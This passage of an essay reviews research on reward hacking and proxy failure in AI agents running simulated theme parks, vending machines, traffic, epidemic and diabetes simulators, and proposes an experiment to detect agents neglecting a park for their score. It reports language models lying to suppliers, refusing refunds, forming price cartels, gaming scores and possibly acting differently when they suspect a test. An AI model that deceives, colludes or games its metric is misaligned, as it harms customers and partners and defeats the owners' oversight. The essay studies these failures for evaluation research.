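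Ramp didn't score Claude on park value or any other measure. It streamed the game and published a video, but its write-up has no final ratings, repeated runs or comparison with a human player. In *We Put Claude Code in Rollercoaster Tycoon*, a discussion iamwil started on the forum Hacker News, a reader called fnordpiglet compared the write-up to a research paper that has a methods section but tells readers to watch a film for the conclusion. Another reader replied that it does describe Claude's strengths and weaknesses. The write-up usefully describes which tasks Claude could do, but doesn't show whether the park was healthier at the end.

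It also contains no clear case of Claude neglecting upkeep. In the opening scene, Claude plans to hire mechanics before the coasters start to fail and to raise the entrance fee while guests are satisfied. Both plans are sensible, but the scene reads more like an advertisement than a record of a particular run.

Newer models would probably do better. 焦生肉 (2026) reported in *AIが独力でSF開拓シム『RimWorld』をクリア！？* that GPT-6.0 Astra finished the colony simulator RimWorld by itself in about 15 hours of running time, searching the web and writing its own strategy guide. But RimWorld is a different game, and Astra's instructions were to make every decision itself and finish, so the result is better evidence of competence than of how an agent treats a park it has to keep running.

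### Management through dashboards

Ramp concludes that general-purpose agents are held back mainly by hard-to-read environments and poor interfaces. Claude did well with tables and badly with the letter map, which fits this conclusion but also fits a simpler explanation, that the model was bad at spatial reasoning. Giving Claude a better map would have helped to separate the two, but Ramp didn't report such a test. The conclusion also suits a company that builds agents and business interfaces, and Ramp chose this game because its windows resemble business software.

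OpenRCT2's dashboards are unusually trustworthy because the game tracks every guest's happiness and every ride's downtime, and can report them instantly. A real park's manager has to rely on surveys and inspection records, which may be late or wrong. So even if Ramp is right about the game, Claude's skill with exact figures is only limited evidence that it could manage a business from that business's reports.

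Dashboards can also make a faulty park look finished. According to the documentation for *rct2-agent*, a newer program that connects AI agents to OpenRCT2, a path one level higher or lower than its neighbor looks complete from above, but guests can't walk across the gap. When the agent places a path, the program therefore reports which neighboring tiles the path failed to connect to and by how much. A check like this might have caught some of Claude's mistakes.

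Ramp's developers faced a similar problem with their own software. They didn't know C++, the language OpenRCT2 uses, and had AI tools write the code over about 40 hours. They let Claude report bugs while it played, and when it rarely had any left to report, they took this as a moderately reliable sign that everything worked. Claude would detect a command that failed outright, but it would be much less likely to detect one that returned a wrong number that looked plausible, because it got most of its information about the park through the same commands.

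How long an agent waits before measuring also affects what it finds. The documentation for *rct2-agent* recommends taking measurements, making changes, advancing the game seven days and measuring again. That is a reasonable way to test a new ticket price, but a bad way to test whether the park needs its mechanics. In the invented park with twelve rides, dismissing two mechanics still looked profitable after a month, so an agent that checked after a week might dismiss another.

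Better dashboards can make upkeep easier to see. *OpenRCT2 MCP AI Park Control*, another connector, gives an agent screenshots, a report on guest complaints and a list of rides that need refurbishing, ranked by downtime and reliability. But this list could become a target too. Refurbishing a ride resets its age and reliability, so an agent told to keep the list short could refurbish rides at the first sign of trouble. The rides would improve, but the park might spend far more than another mechanic would have cost.

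### Running a scenario with a language model

The Python package *pyrct2-agent* gives a language model a scenario and a set of tools, so users can see how the model pursues the scenario's goal. The project pages for *pyrct2-agent*, *rct2-agent* and *OpenRCT2 MCP AI Park Control* report no results, and nobody seems to have published experiments using them yet.

The standard tools in *pyrct2-agent* would make a poor test of neglect because none of the twelve lets the model hire handymen or mechanics. The model can only inspect the park, lay paths, build and demolish rides, and set prices. If litter piled up and rides stayed broken, it wouldn't necessarily have chosen profit over upkeep. The package's documentation shows how to add a tool for hiring handymen, and a fair experiment would also need one for mechanics and inspections.

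A run may also end too early to show a park's decline. The example configuration allows 200 actions and advances the game 200 ticks for each, which comes to 40,000 ticks, or nearly two and a half months. A park that opens in March would reach only mid-May, before much wear shows and well before an October deadline. Playing all eight months of the first year at that pace would take about 655 actions and require raising the example's limit of 100,000 ticks. The configuration also stops the run once the model meets the scenario's objective, so the experimenter wouldn't see what happened to the park afterwards.

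The underlying package, *pyrct2*, offers much more control. Version 0.10.0, from June 2026, can run the game without a display, hire staff, and read the rating, cash, weather, guest complaints and the state of every ride. An experimenter could save these data each month without showing them to the model, then compare a park's revenue with the condition of its rides.

The same package can turn on cheats. Its example creates 50 guests with one command, so a model with full access and a guest-count goal could fill the park without building anything. The twelve standard tools in *pyrct2-agent* don't include that command, and an experimenter who adds more tools should leave it out.

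## Evidence from traffic, epidemic and vending-machine simulators

Nobody seems to have published a park experiment that recorded both the agent's score and the condition in which it left the park. Researchers have run equivalent experiments in simulators of road traffic, epidemics and diabetes treatment, training agents on one quantity and separately measuring the one they cared about. Vending-machine simulators offer less direct evidence. They score language models only on money, but the company behind the best-known one has also described how the models treated suppliers, customers and rivals while earning it.

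### When a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when an incomplete reward does harm. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's reward depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so eventually the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot increases its reward step by step until it is as close as possible to its maximum.

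If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, put the freed resources into a rewarded attribute and get more reward, so the process wouldn't have settled.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot leaves the human worse off than at the start if two conditions hold. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and an attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The lower that attribute can fall, the worse the outcome. The result holds for any reward that omits at least one attribute, however the robot optimises it.

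As an invented example, suppose a manager has $100 a day to divide between advertising and maintenance, both of which have diminishing returns. The park's draw is the square root of the dollars spent on advertising, and its condition is the square root of the dollars spent on maintenance. The owner cares about the sum of draw and condition but rewards the manager only for draw.

| Advertising | Maintenance | Draw | Condition | Value to the owner |
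|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $36 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| $64 | $36 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| $81 | $19 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| $100 | $0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The manager first spends the idle $28, and the owner gains. After that, every extra dollar of advertising comes out of maintenance, and the park ends up worth less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example of a content recommender with four attributes, whichever two they put in the reward.

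If a safety inspector required the manager to spend at least $25 a day on maintenance, the manager would stop at $75 and $25. The park would then be worth about 13.7 to the owner, which is still more than at the start. A legal minimum can therefore make an incomplete reward safe enough to use without improving the reward itself.

The theorem doesn't cover all maintenance, because it assumes that resources spent on one attribute are lost to the others, and some repairs pay for themselves in ticket sales. The invented park with twelve rides therefore fits the theorem when its guests are short of cash, but not when a shortage of rides limits their spending.

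Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot can hold every attribute missing from the reward constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them all. Or the human can keep changing the reward, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. With $64 spent on draw and $36 on condition, another dollar adds about 0.06 to draw and 0.08 to condition, so the owner should start rewarding condition. Repeating this leads to an even split worth 14.1.

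The second remedy works only if the manager wastes nothing and changes the park slowly compared with how often the owner checks. If the manager would wreck the rides for a trivial gain in draw, the only option with a guaranteed result is to stop them before they begin.

### Cars that never merge

The theorem describes an agent that optimises perfectly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as imperfect agents get better. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same thing, and one measured only part of the road in a traffic simulator. They trained agents on each faulty reward with reinforcement learning, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the results on the true reward.

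In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a few cars joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

Stopping one car can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars average 20 miles an hour while one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp and the other 19 speed up to 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though one driver is stuck. The average uptime in RollerCoaster Tycoon 2's park rating has a similar weakness, since it can stay high while the best coaster never runs.

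The epidemic simulator used a population modelled on that of Austin, Texas. Each day, the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions, which had five stages. Its reward included public health and the economic cost of restrictions but not the political damage they could do. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restricting people before many are visibly ill can cause unrest.

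True reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine faulty rewards, three of them in traffic. In four of the five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. For a later test, one of the researchers labelled the trained agents in the traffic and epidemic simulators as acceptable or problematic, leaving out the unclear ones. Of the 23 agents trained on average speed, 7 were problematic, as were 6 of the 13 trained without the political cost. The labels compare the agents with one another, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures would be elsewhere.

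Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the traffic simulator, giving agents finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. In the epidemic simulator, more testing of the population, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but slight effect.

More capable agents didn't always do worse. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks usually earned more points in the game itself too, because they flew better and got further. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which counted as survival.

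These small networks learned each task from scratch, so their sizes can't predict when a language model would start to exploit a park. But their results are a reason for caution about the low scores in Mini Amusement Parks. An agent that plays too badly to profit from neglecting its park may look harmless, but agents might start to do so without much warning as they improve.

### Whose goal is the true one

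The epidemic result depends on the researchers' definition of the goal. A health official might well prefer the larger network's policy, which did better on both objectives it was given.

The problem is clearer in the diabetes simulator, where an agent gave insulin to a simulated patient. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reducing the patient's health risk, but defined the true goal as low cost for a patient with little money. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

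Two years later, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same kind of simulator with the roles reversed. The patient's health was the true goal, and the proxy put too much weight on saving insulin. In both experiments, optimising one objective hurt the other, but neither result settles which objective a patient ought to want. A park experiment has the same problem. The same decisions will look like good management to someone who defines the goal as money by October and like neglect to someone who defines it as park health.

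### The distance from a trusted manager

People usually choose a proxy because it has worked so far. Among parks with ordinary managers, the better ones probably do earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of *reward hacking* on this kind of correlation. They start with a *base policy*, a trusted way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A quantity qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy would.

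This definition is close to the stricter test of proxy failure used here, which also compares the agent with a sensible manager. The main difference is that a badly trained agent could meet the definition without gaining anything on the proxy, which would count as poor play under the stricter test.

Average speed and short commutes were positively correlated under the human-like driving that Laidlaw and colleagues used as a baseline, but negatively correlated among Pan and colleagues' agents. Defining a proxy relative to a base policy helps explain this difference, because the correlation depends on who is driving. A park owner therefore can't assume that a measure tested on one kind of manager will work for another.

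To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's situations become less like those of the base policy. They prove that

gain on the goal ≥ (gain on the proxy − √(1 − r²) × distance) ÷ r

where *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy. Each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation under it. The distance is the square root of a standard measure called the chi-squared divergence. It grows quickly when the agent often gets into situations that were rare under the base policy.

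Suppose a trusted manager's coaster is broken on 5% of days, and the correlation between takings and park health is 0.8. An agent whose coaster is broken on 10% of days is at a distance of about 0.23 from the manager, so its takings must rise by at least 0.14 standard deviations before the formula guarantees that the park is no worse off. If the coaster is broken on half the days, the distance is about 2.06 and takings must rise by at least 1.24 standard deviations. Any other differences between the two parks would raise these thresholds. An agent whose takings rise by less hasn't necessarily harmed the park, but the formula no longer guarantees that it hasn't.

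The penalty worked well in two of the three realistic control simulators and modestly in the third. The table gives the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
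| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent did 25 times as badly as the human-like drivers it was meant to improve on. With the penalty, agents achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true goal would have brought in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only 21% in the epidemic simulator. The penalty keeps agents close to a trusted policy, which prevents disasters but can also rule out better strategies that nobody has tried.

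These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several types and strengths of penalty and reported the strength that gave the best true reward. Someone who could see only the proxy couldn't identify that strength. One type of penalty had a respectable median of −1.34 in traffic, but the standard deviation across five training runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

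The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares actions or situations. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty for choosing different actions from the base policy. In the diabetes simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost identical to the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising unfamiliar situations caught the drift. A park manager who trims a few dollars from upkeep every day would be a similar case, because no single decision looks unusual and the damage shows only in the condition of the rides.

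Even detecting a bad agent is hard. Pan and colleagues tried to do so by comparing agents' actions with those of a trusted one, but no single method worked in every simulator. In the epidemic simulator, the average difference in actions was no better than guessing. The gap between the largest and smallest differences ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, perhaps because the bad agents behaved normally on most days.

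### Paying for a means as though it were the end

*Reward for the wrong stage* is a subtler fault than leaving something out of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one. The final goal pays a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before trying again. If the intermediate goal pays even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent may do best by never leaving it. To use invented numbers, an agent that earns 100 from the final goal every 50 days averages 2 a day, so it earns more by staying at an intermediate goal that pays 5 a day.

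Cash is a means of this kind in a park, since it is there to pay for rides, staff and repairs. An agent rewarded each day in proportion to its bank balance might stop spending. The reward used to train agents in Mini Amusement Parks avoids this particular problem because it is the daily *change* in park value, so holding cash earns nothing.

The problem also arises when a computer learns the reward from people's choices. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits such a reward into a part that tracks what people find acceptable and a part that only happened to be rewarded in the training data. In one example, the combined reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it makes people accept fewer results.

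### A year with a vending machine

The language models in most business simulators haven't been trained on the score and get the goal from their instructions. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulated vending machine to test whether a model could keep a simple business running for a long time. Each task was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs, which mainly reflects poor play.

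Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes the current, harder version in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model gets $500 and one simulated year, during which it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for its location. Suppliers may overcharge, change terms or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. According to the instructions, the model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

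Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares the models' balances when they play alone. It also compares their conduct, both alone and in the "arena", where several models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
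| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The balances leave out the fees for running the models, which are about $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Deducting these fees would reduce Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

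Some of the lies helped directly. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its price history. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so these reports shouldn't include ordinary memory lapses.

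### Does misconduct pay?

A single lie can earn money, but comparing the models doesn't show that dishonest ones earn more. The richest model never lied, and Grok 4.7, whose misconduct was the most varied, earned about $5,000 less. Skill at finding cheap suppliers and negotiating patiently probably matters much more than dishonesty.

Comparisons between one company's models seem more promising, but they are also hard to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, although it still joined some price cartels. Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5. But both results come from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain the drop.

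Conduct also didn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and that it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 later set a record balance while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

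It's debatable whether any of this is proxy failure. An owner who wants only money might be pleased with a cheap soda, however the manager got it. Refusing refunds and keeping unpaid goods are clearly bad for an owner who wants suppliers and customers to still deal with the business next year. But the score is based only on the bank balance at the end of the year, so nobody knows how much their goodwill would have been worth.

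The models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had come only twelfth. The model recalled the research paper behind the benchmark, suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the published rules include dishonest suppliers and costly refund demands. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more honest than in a real business, or more willing to cheat people it believes are imaginary.

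### Rules of thumb and businesses that barely try

*AutoVend* (2026) resembles running a park more than a single-machine simulation does, because its agents have more to coordinate. They manage 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with shared stock, delivery delays and charges for physical work such as visiting the machines. Four of the five language models did worse than simple stock-control rules. Agents with good overall returns still had gaps in coordination, and improving one operational measure didn't necessarily make the business grow faster. An owner who judged these agents on a single measure, even a sensible operational one, could therefore pick the wrong agent.

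A very short horizon can make doing almost nothing the best strategy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, models start their own businesses with real money and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having spent only $65 per business on advertising.

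That ranking accurately records profit over 77 hours, but it doesn't show which business is best. A new company normally spends money before it has customers, so a model that built a business worth keeping could easily rank below one that did nothing.

### Keeping a quantity in balance

Some quantities in a park are best kept near a target, such as the average ride intensity in Mini Amusement Parks. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models could manage such quantities over many steps. In its deliberately simple tasks, a model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals that each had diminishing returns.

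The models often identified what to do and did it well for a while. But in some runs they later began increasing a quantity further and further past its target, or optimizing for one goal and not the others. Once this started, they usually didn't recover.

This looks like an agent turning into a maximiser, but the model may just be repeating its own moves after seeing a long record of them. Either way, a short test would not reveal the problem, and a park manager that began by hiring sensibly could still end up buying roller coasters every day. In Vending-Bench 2 and Mini Amusement Parks, agents are told to make as much money as possible, so maximising follows their instructions. The drift in BioBlue is more worrying because the agents were told to do something else.

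### How far a park resembles these settings

Evidence from these simulators may not apply to theme parks. The closest parallel is competition for a shared, limited resource. Cars compete for the same road, and a vending business uses the same cash for refunds and new stock, much as a park uses the same cash for repairs and advertising. The epidemic and diabetes simulators also show delayed damage, since today's decision affects infections or blood sugar later. The car stalled on the ramp is a weaker comparison because its passengers start losing time immediately.

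Suppliers' trust in the vending-machine simulator is the closest these experiments come to an asset that the score doesn't measure. But trust isn't much like a ride that wears out and costs thousands of dollars to repair. None of the traffic, epidemic or diabetes experiments included a budget for equipment maintenance.

Training is another important difference. The traffic agents practised on the proxy until they discovered for themselves that blocking the ramp exploited it. A language model playing a park for the first time has to work out that neglect would raise its score, or find this by chance within a single game. The traffic results therefore apply more directly to agents trained on park value than to GPT-5 reading a manual.

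Neglecting customers can also reduce later business in a simulated park, but apparently not in the vending-machine simulator. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that determine sales, but not how the business has treated earlier customers. In RollerCoaster Tycoon 2, unhappy guests can slow new arrivals, but only after the park rating has fallen far enough. Until then, disappointing a guest has no more effect on new arrivals than refusing a refund has on vending-machine sales.

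## How to test whether an agent is sacrificing the park for its score

Nobody seems to have run this proposed experiment in a park simulator. Researchers would tell an AI agent to manage a park and maximise one number, while they separately recorded the park's condition. They would then check whether the agent had raised the number by letting the park decline.

MAPs is the easier place to start. Its code is public, and its daily report lists the park's cash and rating, the cleanliness of every path tile and the uptime of every ride. But a ride's chance of breaking down after each run doesn't change with age, and the easy and medium modes have no debt, so some kinds of damage can't happen there. OpenRCT2, where rides age and parks can borrow, would suit a second round of tests.

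### What to record

Researchers would record five measures of the park's health that don't count toward the agent's score: uptime, cleanliness, repair backlog, park rating, and cash minus debt. Uptime should be weighted by each ride's capacity, so that a working carousel can't make up for a broken coaster. The repair backlog is the cost of fixing every ride that is out of service. In MAPs, a park with one broken $100,000 coaster and two broken $18,000 coasters has a backlog of $6,120.

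These figures should come from the simulator, not the agent's own reports. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents in a simulated coffee supply chain inflate their numbers under pressure to meet performance targets, because such targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms.

### The same agent with different scores

Four groups of runs would use the same model, maps and instructions, except for the sentence that tells the agent what to maximise. Each group would have a different goal: revenue, the number of guests, the average park rating or the final park value.

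A simple program that plays the same maps by fixed rules would serve as a baseline. It might hire a janitor whenever the dirtiest tile fell below a certain level of cleanliness, hire a mechanic whenever a ride stayed broken overnight, and otherwise build the most profitable ride it could afford.

Fixed rules can be hard to beat. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), 16 models bought stock for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days, and only three earned more on average than a buying rule that never changed. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, and a rule-based manager finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. However, Chen and colleagues chose the manager's settings by searching for good results on the same score. If researchers tuned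 the park's baseline that way, its rules might also raise the score at the park's expense.

An agent that beats the baseline on its score but leaves a less healthy park meets the definition of proxy failure. Comparing the four groups helps show whether the score was responsible. If uptime ends at 80% in the revenue group and 95% in the rating group, the goal made a difference. If all four groups leave equally broken parks, the cause is probably something else.

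### The continuation test

When play stops on day 50, the researchers would save the park's state and let a fixed manager run it for 50 more days. This manager would clean, repair, restock and rehire, but build nothing. It would do the same with the baseline's park.

Suppose the agent's park is worth $120,000 on day 50 and the baseline's is worth $110,000. Over the next 50 days, the fixed manager earns $30,000 from the agent's park and $55,000 from the baseline's. By day 100, the agent's park has gone from $10,000 ahead to $15,000 behind.

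The continuation should run once with the cash each park had on day 50 and once with equal cash. The first run tests the whole park, including its ability to pay for repairs, and the second isolates the state of its rides, paths and reputation. MAPs allows one action a day, so rehiring two janitors and a mechanic takes three days. Each saved park needs several continuations to average out luck, but these incur no model fees.

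CEO-Bench shows what such a test could reveal. Its score is the cash in the bank on day 500, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best run finished with $11.3 million, second only to Claude Fable 5's $12.6 million. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Fable 5 still had some in the final week, so a new manager would have taken over very different companies despite the similar scores. The final balance doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its customers deliberately. It may have lost them unintentionally, since the model's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190.

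Bansal and colleagues' simulator can already do most of what a continuation test requires. It can restore a business to its state on any morning and replay the following days with the same chance events. They used this to check whether a decision a model failed to make would have helped.

### Asking for a healthy park

An agent may leave rides broken because repairs would lower its score or because it is bad at running parks. To tell which, a fifth group would play the same maps with instructions to leave the park in the best possible condition for a manager who takes over on day 50.

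If the agent keeps the rides running under these instructions but not when told to maximise revenue, it can maintain the park and the revenue goal led it not to. If it leaves rides broken in both cases, inability is the better explanation.

Reading the agent's notes can't replace this comparison, because models often fail to act on what they write. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases where the model had written a forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol noted that they should restock after a shortage, they increased their orders in only 8 of 50 cases. Replaying those episodes with the recommended orders raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A park agent that writes "the coaster needs a mechanic" and hires nobody may be making the same mistake.

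| Score compared with the baseline | Park compared with the baseline | Park when asked for health | What this would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Worse | Good | The agent sacrificed a park it could have maintained |
| Higher | Worse | Poor | Proxy failure, but the agent may not know how to maintain a park |
| Lower | Worse | Poor | Poor play |
| Lower | Worse | Good | The goal led to neglect, but the neglect didn't pay |
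| Higher | Worse on day 50, but earns as much afterwards | Good | The next manager could reverse the damage cheaply |
| Higher | As good or better | Good | No sacrifice on these maps |

### How many runs it would take

GPT-5's MAPs results are a reasonable basis for planning. Its easy-mode average of 8.80% had a standard deviation of 8.49 percentage points. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs

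n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8.49² ÷ 4² ≈ 71 runs

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At $3.75 a run, 71 runs cost about $266. All five groups would cost about $1,330, a little less than the roughly $1,500 that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues spent on their paper's experiments. By the same formula, their nine runs per model and difficulty level would reliably detect only differences of at least 11 points, which is more than GPT-5 scored.

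Comparing each of the four scores with the health goal creates four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the comparisons raises the number of runs needed to about 101 per group. This calculation uses the spread in park value, and uptime or cleanliness may vary much more or less. A small pilot would measure how much they vary, and a newer model would need its own pilot.

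Pairing runs by map could reduce the number of runs needed. The researchers would compare two runs on the same map, one from each group, and average the differences across pairs, so that differences in map difficulty cancel out. If paired runs have a correlation of *r*, each group needs 71 × (1 − *r*) runs, or 36 when *r* is 0.5.

How many runs pairing saves depends on the agent. The simplified reinforcement-learning agent in MAPs has an overall spread of 4.33 points but only about 0.85 within a map, so pairing would cut the runs needed to detect a one-point difference from nearly 300 per group to about a dozen. But that agent would need retraining for each score, and because training runs also vary, the researchers would have to train several agents per score. For GPT-5, the spread within a map is about 9.3 points, slightly more than its overall spread. Both within-map estimates are rough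 because they rest on three runs per map, but they suggest that pairing by layout alone would not reduce the number of runs needed for GPT-5.

Starting both runs from the same saved park should work better. GPT-5 could play for 30 days, and then copies of its park would continue for 20 days with different goals. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of better instructions from 24 shared starting points, with a standard error of $332. The standard error was $1,133 when they measured the effect of training by comparing two sets of 12 complete quarters. The two comparisons involved different businesses, so the gain in precision is only approximate. This design would miss any neglect that began before day 30.

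Chance events should match across copies as far as possible. Chen and colleagues use separate random number generators for different parts of their simulation, so an extra decision in one part doesn't change chance events in the others.

### Changing the score

If the experiment found that agents sacrificed the park, the next step would be to rerun it with a different score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores, which need a different reward, from loopholes in the environment, which need bug fixes or tighter limits, such as removing cheat commands.

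*Pricing resale by condition* would discourage neglect near the end of the game. MAPs pays the full resale price even for a broken ride, so the $4,500 coaster repair wasn't worthwhile when the remaining runs would earn only $4,000. If a broken ride's resale price fell by the cost of the repair, the manager would lose the $4,500 either way, and repairing the coaster would leave the park $4,000 better off. This wouldn't discourage an agent from neglecting the park's cleanliness or reputation, which have no resale price. Too large a deduction could also lead an agent to close rides. If each breakdown took $30,000 off the coaster's resale price and each run had a 4% chance of a breakdown, a run would earn $1,000 but lose an average of $1,200, so an agent that could close rides would close the coaster.

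*Scoring the continuation period* would add the fixed manager's earnings after day 50 to the agent's score. Neglected rides and unhappy guests would then lower the score by reducing those earnings, so nobody would have to price them separately. However, an agent that knows the fixed manager's rules can tailor the park to that manager, and damage that appears after the continuation ends still doesn't affect the score. Bansal and colleagues use a version of the same idea that requires no extra play. Their score writes off stock that won't sell before it spoils, and deducts an estimate of the next 28 days' lost orders from customers who have received short deliveries. It covers only the losses its designers anticipated.

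*Hiding the end date* prevents an agent from timing its neglect. If every day has a 2% chance of being the last, the agent can always expect about 50 more days, and a repair that pays for itself within a week is always worth making. In MAPs, the researchers would have to remove the date from the instructions, the manual and the daily report. This doesn't help when neglect is profitable from the first day, as it can be when guests spend all their money anyway. An agent may also guess the wrong date. In one run of *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulation of online retail, Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the end and stopped filling vacant product slots with 83 days left.

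*Minimum standards* would disqualify a park whose uptime or cleanliness fell below a set level. They limit the damage, but the agent has no reason to exceed the minimum and may find an easy way to meet it. If the standard applied to the lowest uptime of any ride, an agent could pass by selling its broken coaster. MAPs would pay the full resale price, so park value wouldn't change and the agent would avoid the repair bill. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) offers a good way to test such standards. It builds a known gap between the reward and the true goal into a small cleaning simulation to measure exactly how much a constraint helps.

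*Averaging several measures* penalizes an agent for ruining one of them, but a large gain in another can still compensate. The invented park that laid off three mechanics raised its revenue by 24% while uptime fell from 97% to 84%. If the score averages uptime with revenue as a share of its starting level, it rises from 0.985 to 1.04. Multiplying the two doesn't help, because the score still rises, from 0.97 to 1.04. Using the lower of the two helps, because the score falls from 0.97 to 0.84. But then the agent gains nothing from improving whichever measure is already higher, and one badly chosen measure can determine the whole score.

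*Unannounced inspection* needs a fine large enough to outweigh the savings from neglect. If neglecting to clean saves $204 a day and an inspector comes on one day in ten, the fine must exceed $2,040. An agent may still maintain only what it expects the inspector to check. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar problem in coding agents, whose software did better on the tests used during development than on held-out uses implied by the same specification. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had a gap. A failed inspection may therefore reflect poor play as much as gaming.

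Scoring the continuation period, with its length chosen at random, is probably the best of these changes because it comes closest to measuring park health itself. Pricing resale by condition is easy enough to add as well. Any health measure added to the score is no longer an independent check on it, so the researchers should keep some measures out.

### What the agent believes about its grading

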